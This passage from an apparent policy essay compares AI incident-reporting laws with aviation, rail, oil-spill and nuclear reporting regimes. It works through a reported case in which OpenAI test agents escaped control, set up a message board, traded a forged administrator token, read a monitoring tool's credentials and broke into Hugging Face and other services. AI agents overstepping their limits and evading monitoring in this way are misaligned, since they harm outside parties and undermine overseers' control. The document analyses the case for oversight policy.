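The drop from one witness to two is by far the largest, and it depends on the assumption that one report clears everybody. If a rule penalised each silent witness whatever the others did, each would compare 30 with 40 and report, and the company would receive the same report several times.

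Przepiorka and Diekmann tested the volunteer's dilemma on 252 students in Zurich. One player could steal money from two or five others, and any victim could pay to recover everyone's money. Victims paid less often in the larger groups. When the researchers charged one victim 25 and the rest 35, the groups tended to leave the job to the victim charged less. Over repeated rounds, these victims came to act as often in large groups as in small ones. A developer could copy this by making one person on each shift responsible for reporting, since people lose less standing by doing what everyone knows is their job.

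Studies suggest that the bystander effect occurs in workplaces too. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) combined data on teams at a large company with two experiments. The company study covered 132 employees and their managers, and the experiments involved 163 students and 440 working adults, according to Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019). People were less willing to raise a problem with management when more of their colleagues knew about it. This held even after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would do any good. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be especially likely where employees get on well with their managers, because each can assume that somebody else will mention the problem. The manager of an open, friendly team may therefore underestimate the effect.

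In the largest of these experiments, by contrast, team size made little difference to whether people volunteered. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people online to rate user comments for hate speech, then asked for a volunteer from each team to rate a second batch. One volunteer was enough to earn the whole team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size mattered only when the researchers told workers that the extra task had no importance beyond the money.

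That is encouraging for AI incidents, which staff presumably regard as important. But volunteering in that study took a few minutes of work, and nobody risked a job or a visa. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports nearly the opposite result from a laboratory game about dividing money. About 60% of insiders revealed what they knew when nobody else could. The share fell to 20% when a second insider could also speak up and the only reason to do so was concern for others. It did not fall when speaking up was also in the insider's own interest.

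Good motives still led people to act in a large group in one experiment but not in the other, and nobody has run either experiment on an AI developer's staff. Making one person responsible has the advantage that it doesn't depend on which result applies to them.

Having several witnesses can also delay a report. Barbieri and Konrad model groups in which each member knows only how much they themselves would lose by acting, and waits for someone else to go first. A person with a given amount to lose waits longer in a larger group, but someone may still act sooner, presumably because a larger group is more likely to include a person with very little to lose.

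### Doubt, loyalty and conscience

So far, the engineer has known that the event was an incident, but early on people often don't know. An engineer who reports a harmless glitch may still look foolish, so R applies either way, while staying silent is penalized only if the event turns out to matter. Even with a full waiver, someone who is 50% sure that the event is an incident expects to lose 30 by reporting and 0.5 × 40 = 20 by staying silent, so they say nothing. With these numbers, only people who are more than 75% sure will report.

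That is a serious problem for early reporting, because the first person to see something odd is often the least certain about it. The OpenAI staff who found the agents' message board may not have known how important it was. If a quick, informal report lowered a person's standing by only 10, people would report once they were more than 25% sure. Raising the penalty for silence would also lead people to report doubtful cases, but serious reports might then get lost among trivial ones.

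Loyalty to colleagues can keep a person silent even when a waiver protects the reporter. If reporting would get a teammate into trouble, and the engineer minds this as much as losing 15, the total loss from reporting rises to 45 and the engineer is again better off staying silent. A waiver that also covers colleagues' honest mistakes would address this better than one that covers only the first person to report.

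Conscience, by contrast, makes a person more likely to report. If the engineer's guilt about never reporting counts as a loss of 50, permanent silence brings a total loss of 90, so even a report without a waiver is better, with a loss of 80. Something like this guilt must be common, because otherwise few of the insiders in the game run by Choo and colleagues would have spoken up when they had nothing to gain. It may also explain why the two OpenAI employees put their warning in writing. The basic formula leaves conscience out, so it will predict too much silence among people who care about the harm.

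Conscience has less effect on when an engineer reports than on whether they report. An engineer who intends to report if the problem persists can wait without feeling guilty, and waiting still costs only 32. That changes if the engineer believes somebody could get hurt in the meantime. *The effect of IT failure impact and personal morality*, another laboratory experiment on troubled software projects, found that the expected impact of a failure directly affected whether people thought they ought to report it. An engineer who doesn't know where an escaped agent has gone may see no reason to hurry.

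## Writing the duty to report: what, by whom and how fast

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's SB 53 was the only US law in force that required AI developers to report serious incidents, and it probably did not cover the break-in. In this case, the definition of an incident and when the reporting period starts would have mattered more than the length of the deadline. Comparisons of the state laws tend to focus on the deadline, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

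Two of the state laws were finalised only in 2026. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) set the final text of the RAISE Act. The governor signed it on 27 March, according to a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its tests the next day. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the deadlines. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises them for staff at AI developers.

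| Rule | The clock starts when the developer... | Time allowed | Who receives the report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
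| Illinois SB 315 | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state's emergency agency and its attorney general | January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

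All three states cut the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Federal law adds little for now. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it without a specific trigger, such as a data breach or an effect on investors. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill with the daily penalties, would change that. So would another bill Merken and Scarcella describe, which would require companies to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

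### Which events count

SB 53 applies to four kinds of "critical safety incidents", which are listed in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text. In that text, weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

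| Event that SB 53 covers | Did it happen at OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Almost certainly not, given the size of the damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

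The fourth kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit security flaws, not whether they would deceive it, so the exclusion may not apply. There was also some deception. CyberScoop reports that an agent traded a forged administrator token for a properly signed one, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the agents read credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that stealing a password is ordinary hacking and that none of this made a catastrophe materially more likely, and a court might rule either way.

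The agents' actions inside OpenAI may therefore have been reportable even though the attack on Hugging Face, taken alone, probably was not. An on-call engineer would also have had to estimate the change in catastrophic risk before knowing whether the law applied.

New York and Illinois copied the same four events almost word for word. New York's legislature had passed a broader version in June 2025. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The case for counting the escapes in May and June 2026 would have been much stronger under that wording. New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but the 2026 amendment repealed the broader wording and left the state with a narrower list of events than its legislature had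 first passed.

In August 2026 OpenAI proposed widening SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording closely matches the Hugging Face attack, and "could" would also cover near misses. But the passage Engadget quotes covers monitoring, not reporting. California's governor signed two more AI laws in September, but both concern independent auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not of its definition of an incident, which needs review most.

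All three states count models that a developer uses only internally. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, whether or not outsiders can use it, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI described the model that drove most of the attack as internal-only and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, so it probably meets that threshold.

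The European position is nearly the reverse. The code covers a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, so it fits the Hugging Face case well. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin noted that the reporting rules may therefore not cover the model that did most of the work. Much could depend on whether GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market when it took part.

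Near misses are harder to write into law because there are so many of them. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim considered the problem in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They separate the choice of how much harm triggers a report from the choice of which types of event to cover, and discuss requiring reports above a threshold while offering a voluntary channel for other events. A drafter could then require prompt reports of serious events without requiring the same for every near miss.

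For AI agents, a report could be mandatory whenever an agent reaches a computer, account or network that its task did not allow, whatever the effect on catastrophic risk. An engineer can see when this happens. OpenAI has admitted to over 80 losses of control, which suggests that a regulator could handle the resulting reports, at least from one company. Failed attempts are probably far more common, and developers could report them as a count. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the count could go in the same document.

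### Who has to report

Under all of these rules, the developer must report, not any member of its staff. The three state acts also place no duty on the company that suffers the attack, although members of the public can send in reports. Under the EU code, developers must also tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report an incident.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but its fines for failing to report apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's act has the same gap, as a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI shows. A small company with a very capable model would have a duty to report but would not be fined under either act for ignoring it.

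A duty on the company can still reach its staff through company rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and penalises them for breaking their own framework. If a developer's framework gave staff 24 hours to tell a named manager about an escape, the company would be legally bound to ensure they met that deadline. A regulator who wants earlier internal reports could start by asking what each framework requires of the person on call.

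### Whose discovery starts the clock

SB 53 does not define "discovering" a critical safety incident, so it is largely unclear when seeing something odd becomes discovery. The law requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), so an engineer's suspicion would not start the reporting period.

Legislators in New York and Illinois tried to close that gap. Under both laws, the reporting period can start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a manager cannot delay it by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. In New York, it can also start from a "determination" that an incident occurred. The act joins the two starting points with "or" and does not specify that the earlier one governs, so a company that took three weeks to make a determination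 might argue that it still had 72 hours to report. The sponsor's summary, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, supports the stricter reading, since it says developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids the problem by omitting determination as a starting point.

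A reporting deadline that runs from the company's own decision gives the company a reason to postpone that decision. US carmakers must tell the safety regulator within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. General Motors admitted in 2014 that it had missed that deadline over a faulty ignition switch, which some of its engineers had known about for roughly ten years. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission tries to prevent stalling by requiring companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay.

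None of the AI laws settles whose knowledge counts as the company's. US law generally attributes to an employer what its staff learn about matters within their jobs. On that basis, OpenAI knew on 27 June what its on-call staff knew. A court might also combine what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash transactions, and approved an instruction telling jurors to add together the knowledge of the bank's employees. Other courts have been wary of this approach, but it fits OpenAI well, because the on-call staff knew about the message board and the people handling the next alert knew about the administrator access.

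If the reporting deadline ran only from when a senior manager learned of an incident, managers would benefit from not being told. Under such a rule, the 22 days between the June alert and the one on 19 July would not have counted toward OpenAI's deadline. Managers could keep themselves uninformed by leaving the escalation rules vague, without telling anyone to keep quiet.

The federal rule on breaches of medical records shows how to write this better. It treats a hospital as having discovered a breach on the first day that anyone in its workforce, other than the person who committed it, knows about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under this wording, managers and companies gain nothing by staying uninformed or leaving alerts unread. The wording might not help if a company had no monitor running, so the monitoring that OpenAI proposed could be useful even without a wider duty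 to report.

Counting every employee's knowledge as the company's can discourage late reports. Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the June alert qualified and a manager heard about it only on 19 July. The report would already have been 19 days late, with a maximum penalty of about $19 million. The manager would have a strong reason to decide that the event had never qualified. A drafter could reduce that temptation by lowering the penalty for a company that had trained its staff to report and that told the regulator within a day of management learning of the event. The company should have to prove both.

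### How long the clock should run

The table applies three time limits to four possible starting points in the OpenAI case. It assumes that the event was reportable and that what the staff involved knew counted as the company's knowledge. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

| Starting point | 72 hours ends | 5 days ends | 15 days ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees forbidden internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
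| 27 June: on-call staff investigate the alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| About 5 July: responders find that agents had administrator control | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July: responders begin stopping the tests | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |

The length of the reporting deadline matters most for the two middle starting points. Counting from 27 June, a 72-hour limit would have required a report 11 days before the break-in began, but California's 15-day limit would have expired when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. Counting from late May, even the 15-day limit would have required a report before the break-in.

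A deadline counted from 19 July could not have helped Hugging Face, which had already stopped the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, but starting the clock then would make little difference. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of the deadlines in the bottom row. Under a law with a 72-hour deadline and a late starting point, this would have counted as prompt disclosure.

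The main benefit of a report on 30 June would probably have come from writing it, because somebody would have had to explain the message board in a document that the leaders of the July response could have read before testing resumed. The report would not automatically have prevented the attack. Nobody at OpenAI knew yet that Hugging Face would be a target, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test.

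The state laws require little in a first report, which weakens the usual objection that short deadlines keep staff filling in forms when they should be containing the incident. A first report in California contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, and the developer can amend it later. The EU code requires more, including a root cause analysis, but spreads it over several reports. Developers send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Staged reporting seems a better way to handle uncertainty than a long first deadline, because a regulator can act on an incomplete warning.

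### Who receives the report

In Illinois, the report goes directly to both the attorney general and the emergency agency. California's emergency office and New York's new AI office receive it first, but both can pass it on, and New York's must consider sending it to the attorney general. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. None of the three reporting sections bars the state from using a report as evidence against the company that sent it. Wei and Heim discuss the difference between agencies that regulate an industry and those that only collect reports. An agency with no power to punish will usually receive more reports but can do less in response.

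All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws, which should make developers more candid but also prevents outsiders from checking whether a developer has complied. For example, only OpenAI and the state government can check whether OpenAI filed a report in July. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and it will not name companies.

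The state does not seem to have learned enough through this channel. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and in November his office said it still did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Neither that article nor CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions a missed SB 53 report among the state's claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the problems California still has to solve.

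No reporting section in the three laws requires a developer to warn the companies its agents attack, although those companies need a warning most urgently. Sabin reported that the agents reached a customer of Modal Labs and a user's account at another service, as well as Hugging Face. A duty to warn those affected would do more to limit the harm than a faster report to an emergency office, and it would be simple to draft. The developer would have to tell the owner of any outside system as soon as it had reason to believe that its agent had gained access to that system.

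### Oil spills: a duty on the person in charge

Some older US laws require a particular person to report. Under the Clean Water Act, whoever is in charge of a ship or an industrial site must notify the federal government immediately on learning of a harmful oil spill. Failing to do so is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Under a form of use immunity, prosecutors cannot use the report itself against that person in a criminal case, except to prove perjury or a false statement.

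An oil spill usually has to be reported if it leaves a visible film or sheen on the water, so a ship's captain does not have to estimate the ecological damage before phoning. The captain calls the National Response Center, a single office that the Coast Guard staffs around the clock. In 1976 an appeals court upheld Apex Oil's conviction for not reporting a spill, and treated what its employees knew as the company's own knowledge.

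The immunity doesn't extend to civil penalties. L. O. Ward, an Oklahoma oil operator, reported a spill and received a $500 penalty from the Coast Guard, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the use of his report. Ten years later, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, Congress raised the maximum prison term from one year to five. It also removed the immunity for companies and allowed prosecutors to use evidence they find by following up a report.

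The captain of the Exxon Valdez, Joseph Hazelwood, radioed the Coast Guard about 20 minutes after the tanker ran aground. A jury convicted him of negligently discharging oil, but a state appeals court overturned the conviction in 1992 because of the older, broader immunity. Alaska's supreme court disagreed the next year, reasoning that the authorities would inevitably have found the leaking tanker without his call. Outsiders would probably never notice most escapes inside an AI developer's test systems, so immunity for an engineer who reports one would benefit both the engineer and the government more than it did in Hazelwood's case.

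The Fifth Amendment is another reason to pair a personal duty to report with immunity. It protects people, but not companies, from having to incriminate themselves. The Supreme Court has allowed some reporting duties without immunity, such as drivers' duty to stop and identify themselves after a crash. But a law requiring engineers to report events that might be their own crimes would be more likely to be upheld if it granted immunity.

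An AI version could place the duty on whoever has the authority to stop a test run. On 27 June that was presumably one of the on-call staff, or the manager they advised. That person knows about the event early and can act on it, which is rarely true of a chief executive. But a five-year sentence would be hard to justify until the trigger is as easy to recognise as oil on water. Nobody knows how many small spills go unreported, so it is also hard to say how much the law speeds up spill reports.

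### Nuclear defects: a duty on directors and officers

In the nuclear industry, Congress placed the duty on more senior people. Since 1974, directors and responsible officers of companies that build, own, run or supply nuclear plants have had to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately when they receive information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. The duty applies even if no accident has happened. An individual who "knowingly and consciously" fails to report can face a civil penalty.

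Under the commission's regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, a company had up to 60 days after discovery to evaluate a possible defect, then five working days to inform a director or officer, who had two days to notify the commission. If the same total of about 69 days had applied to the OpenAI alert of 27 June, the deadline would have fallen in early September, more than a week after OpenAI published its full technical report. The regulation also defined discovery as the completion of the document that first identifies the problem, so a slow writer could delay the start of the 60 days.

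A March 2011 audit by the commission's inspector general found that companies running more than a quarter of the country's reactors did not normally report defects under Part 21 unless the defects had also caused an event that other rules made reportable. These companies were treating a rule about hazards as if it applied only to accidents. The auditors attributed much of the underreporting to unclear regulations and guidance. Inspectors also did not routinely check compliance, and the commission had not fined any reactor operator under the rule for at least eight years.

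There was too little enforcement for the audit to be a fair test of whether personal liability makes officers report, but it does show that naming senior people fails to produce reports if the companies below them can interpret the threshold in their own favour. SB 53's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves companies at least as much room to do so. Officers can also easily plead ignorance when the penalty depends on what they knew and the rule gives their staff two months to tell them. To hold an AI executive responsible, a law would need a much shorter internal deadline and inspectors who compare the company's monitoring logs with its filed reports.

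## Protecting the reporter from punishment for the incident: evidence from aviation and rail

The nuclear rule relied on fear of a penalty for not reporting. Aviation regulators have more often promised pilots and air traffic controllers that they will not suffer for reporting. These promises vary in strength, and even the strongest does not protect the reporter completely.

| Protection | What the reporter gets | What it leaves open |
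|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The recipient keeps the reporter's name secret | Colleagues may guess the name, a court may order its release, and the authorities can act on what they learn elsewhere |
| Use immunity | The authority cannot use the report as evidence against the reporter | Punishment based on other evidence, such as logs or a witness |
| Waiver of sanction | No penalty for the reported mistake, within stated limits, even if the authority can prove it | A finding of fault on the record; punishment if the mistake falls outside the limits |
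| Full immunity | No penalty or other adverse action by the authority, whatever the evidence | Lawsuits by victims, and discipline by an employer that made no such promise |

### How NASA's system handles a report

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain in northern Virginia, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own crews, but other airlines did not hear about it, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. The crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US space agency, NASA, has run since April 1976 for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

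NASA got the job of collecting the reports because it has no power to punish pilots. The FAA had wanted to collect them itself, but the main pilots' union told the agency it could not, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone who sees a hazard can send NASA a form. NASA first checks whether the form describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached in both cases. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names before alerting the FAA.

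The reporter's name and contact details are on a detachable strip, so an analyst can phone with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything in the text that could identify the people involved, including company names and aircraft numbers. In the system's early years, they aimed to finish within 72 hours (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Nobody can then force NASA to reveal the name, because NASA no longer has it. The FAA also bars itself from using the reports, or anything derived from them, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents.

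The stamped strip becomes useful if the FAA learns of a mistake some other way, for example from a controller. The pilot can then produce it to claim a waiver of sanction. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
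- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

Some pilots thought the five-year condition meant they could report only once every five years. NASA had to explain that people can report as often as they like, according to AIN's *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2007).

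Eisenbraun recounts an early case that shows how the system can prevent a crash. A pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night got permission to descend to 3,500 feet, then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. He reported it, and his was the second such report. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. Either pilot alone might have looked careless, but two similar reports pointed to a fault in the procedure.

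### What happened when the US granted and withdrew immunity

In the 1950s some US airlines asked for anonymous reports of near misses, but the schemes failed because pilots feared federal discipline. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the regulator at the time, then offered immunity, though it could still act on evidence from other sources. *FAA History Lesson* (Brown, 2008) quotes the official chronology on both points. The Board ended its scheme after about three years because it expected that further reports would only repeat what it already knew.

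The FAA made a much broader promise in 1968. Its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explained that fear of enforcement was keeping many near-collisions in the air from being reported, and that the reports it did get often lacked detail. For one year, the FAA would take no action against anyone involved in a reported near-collision, even if its own investigation uncovered a violation. This was full immunity from the regulator, with no exception for recklessness.

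The FAA extended the offer twice and ended it on 31 December 1971. Its reason was much like the Board's. According to the chronology quoted by Brown (2007) in another *FAA History Lesson*, later data had confirmed the findings of the FAA's first study. Both regulators had treated the reports as a survey, which is complete once the pattern is clear. Ending the reports at that point makes little sense if the purpose is to hear about each new danger in time.

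The effect on reporting is hard to measure. Pilots reported an estimated 2,000 or more near-collisions a year around the time of the immunity. By 1980 the figure was 568, according to *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, a federal table. Eisenbraun also writes that reports "fell dramatically" once the immunity ended, but he gives no count and relies on testimony from people who were defending immunity in 1979. He also says the immunity ended about one year after it began, but it lasted four years.

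The fall in reports fits the theory that pilots stopped reporting when they lost their protection, but the two figures are about a decade apart, and by 1980 NASA was receiving some of the reports that would once have gone to the FAA.

The FAA's counts of near-collisions were also unreliable. After most of the country's air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981 and lost their jobs, the agency cited falling near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the raw reports and found that many had never reached the database. The FAA then raised its 1984 count from 299 to 589 to include missing reports, according to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, a study for Congress. Moore adds that near-collision reports do not track collisions. In 1985, when reports were rising, the US had its second-lowest number of midair collisions in 20 years.

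Better evidence comes from 1976, when NASA took over from the FAA as the recipient of reports. The FAA's own programme, launched the year before, already offered reporters a waiver of punishment, with exceptions for crimes, accidents, recklessness and gross negligence. Reports increased about tenfold when NASA took over, according to Eisenbraun. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records 1,464 reports in NASA's first quarter. The number of dangerous events cannot plausibly have risen tenfold in a year, so most of the increase must have come from better reporting.

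Publicity probably contributed, because pilots' and controllers' organisations that had opposed the FAA programme now urged their members to take part. But their support depended on NASA's role, so the publicity was part of the effect of changing who received the reports. Pilots put little value on the FAA's promise not to punish them while the FAA also received the reports.

### Denmark and the Netherlands

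In the 1990s, Danish air traffic controllers had to report certain incidents, but a report could lead to punishment, and journalists could obtain it under freedom-of-information law. In 2000 the head of their association explained on national television why controllers were not reporting incidents. Parliament changed the law in 2001. Controllers and pilots who report within 72 hours are now immune from penalties, except for accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. The authority must keep their names secret, and it is an offence for officials to leak them or for controllers and pilots to fail to report.

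Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year of its new reporting system, compared with 15 the year before. The Global Aviation Information Network, a group of airlines, unions and regulators, published those figures in 2004 in *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, and advocates of protection have quoted them ever since. The figures overstate the improvement because the new system also collected many minor events that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, which are a fairer comparison, rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

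A threefold rise is still large, and Danish airspace is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year when air traffic fell after the September 11 attacks. But the law combined immunity with secrecy and a penalty for not reporting, and Naviair worked hard to explain it to controllers. The Danish figures therefore support the package as a whole but don't show how much of the increase came from immunity.

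By contrast, the Dutch case ended in convictions even though nobody was hurt. In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility saw a jumbo jet being towed across the runway and stopped in time. A prosecutor charged three controllers with endangering air traffic, and in 2001 a court found two of them guilty and imposed small fines.

Controllers' incident reports then reportedly fell by about half. That figure comes from the aviation side, which opposed the prosecution, and it usually appears without the underlying counts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Frightened controllers working more carefully might explain a little of the drop, but hardly one that large. The law on reporting had not changed, but a fine of a few hundred dollars was apparently enough to change what controllers thought could happen to them. The Dutch prosecution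 service later issued guidance that it would not normally prosecute people over incidents they had reported, unless they had acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

### Railways: a promise from the employer

NASA's waiver binds the FAA but not the airline, which can still dismiss a pilot for a mistake it learns about from another source. The US railways' Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which began as a pilot project in 2007, binds employers as well as the regulator. Each participating railway signs an agreement with its unions and the Federal Railroad Administration. The railway promises not to discipline workers for the close calls they report, and the regulator promises not to penalise them. NASA now receives these reports. A team of workers, managers and regulators studies the reports with names removed and recommends repairs or changes to working practices.

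Researchers working for the regulator measured accidents rather than comparing the number of reports before and after, which would mean little because most of these railways previously had no comparable channel. At one early site, the railway moved about 31% more cars between incidents after the system began. Derailments are harder to hide than near misses, so this is better evidence about safety than a count of reports would be. But the result comes from one site whose managers and unions had volunteered, and they may have been improving safety in other ways.

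The large freight railways mostly stayed out of the close-call reporting program. They all agreed to join only after a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, and talks then stalled over whether they could still discipline some of the workers who reported. In January 2024, Norfolk Southern became the first of them to take part, with about 1,000 workers at three locations, a small part of its workforce. The railways' hesitation suggests that AI developers may not voluntarily give up the power to discipline staff who report incidents.

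### Does protection shelter the culpable?

Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, argued against protection in 1979. At the time, a report to NASA protected everyone involved in the incident, no matter who had sent it. Bond said that this had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline was handing its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. He also argued that the FAA learned almost nothing new from the reports. Bond proposed to end the waiver and keep only the anonymity.

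If Bond's figures are right, the waiver blocked about a quarter of the cases that the FAA would otherwise have completed. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that in about 28% of these cases the agency had failed to ask NASA within the 45 days allowed whether anyone had filed a report, and that in another 40% its equipment or procedures were at fault. In a sample of about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries to NASA from 1978, the reporting system's managers found only 175 that matched a report, and the waiver did not apply in 21 of those.

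The two sides compromised. Since July 1979 the waiver has covered only the person who sends the report, and that person must prove they sent it in time. The FAA also completes its investigation and can record a violation, which counts against the pilot next time.

NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before the change, and the annual figure later reached 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Some of that growth must come from the new rule, since two pilots in the same cockpit now each need their own report. Air traffic also grew. Still, the figures suggest that reporting can continue under a narrower waiver, at least when people trust the recipient. Reynard, who directed the system, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a waiver, but that use immunity was essential.

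Just culture, the practice of forgiving honest mistakes but punishing recklessness and concealment, is a more general answer to Bond's objection. A common way to tell them apart, which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise, is to ask whether a colleague with the same training could have made the same mistake in the same situation. The on-call staff at OpenAI who advised in June that the test need not stop might well pass this check, but an engineer who deleted the logs to hide the message board would not.

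EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied to civil aviation since November 2015, puts this approach into law. Pilots, controllers and other staff must report listed types of events within 72 hours. Governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because of the report, and employers may not penalise staff for what they reported. The protection does not cover anyone who acted wilfully or showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

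The regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so a Dutch-style prosecution is still possible. It also cannot settle in advance who counts as reckless. Employers must write internal rules on this after consulting staff representatives, and each country must have a body to which staff can complain. An AI developer could write similar rules and let staff complain to an outside body. Without some outside check, the managers who set the schedule would also judge whether an engineer had been reckless or had only been rushed by that schedule.

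Protection could also leave victims without evidence. Excluding accidents, as NASA's system does, avoids part of this problem. Use immunity leaves logs, emails and witnesses available, so Hugging Face could prove a break-in without seeing an engineer's report. The promise of protection may not bind victims, however. In 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. Families sued and sought safety reports that pilots had sent under a programme run by the airline, separate from NASA's. In 2008 a federal judge refused to treat those reports as privileged.

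That ruling was fair to the families, but other pilots could see from it that their own confidential reports might end up in court. A legislature could protect the report itself and require the company to preserve the underlying logs and give them to victims. Victims would lose the reporter's explanation of what went wrong, which can matter in a negligence case, but without protection the reporter might never have written it down.

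### Safe harbours for AI

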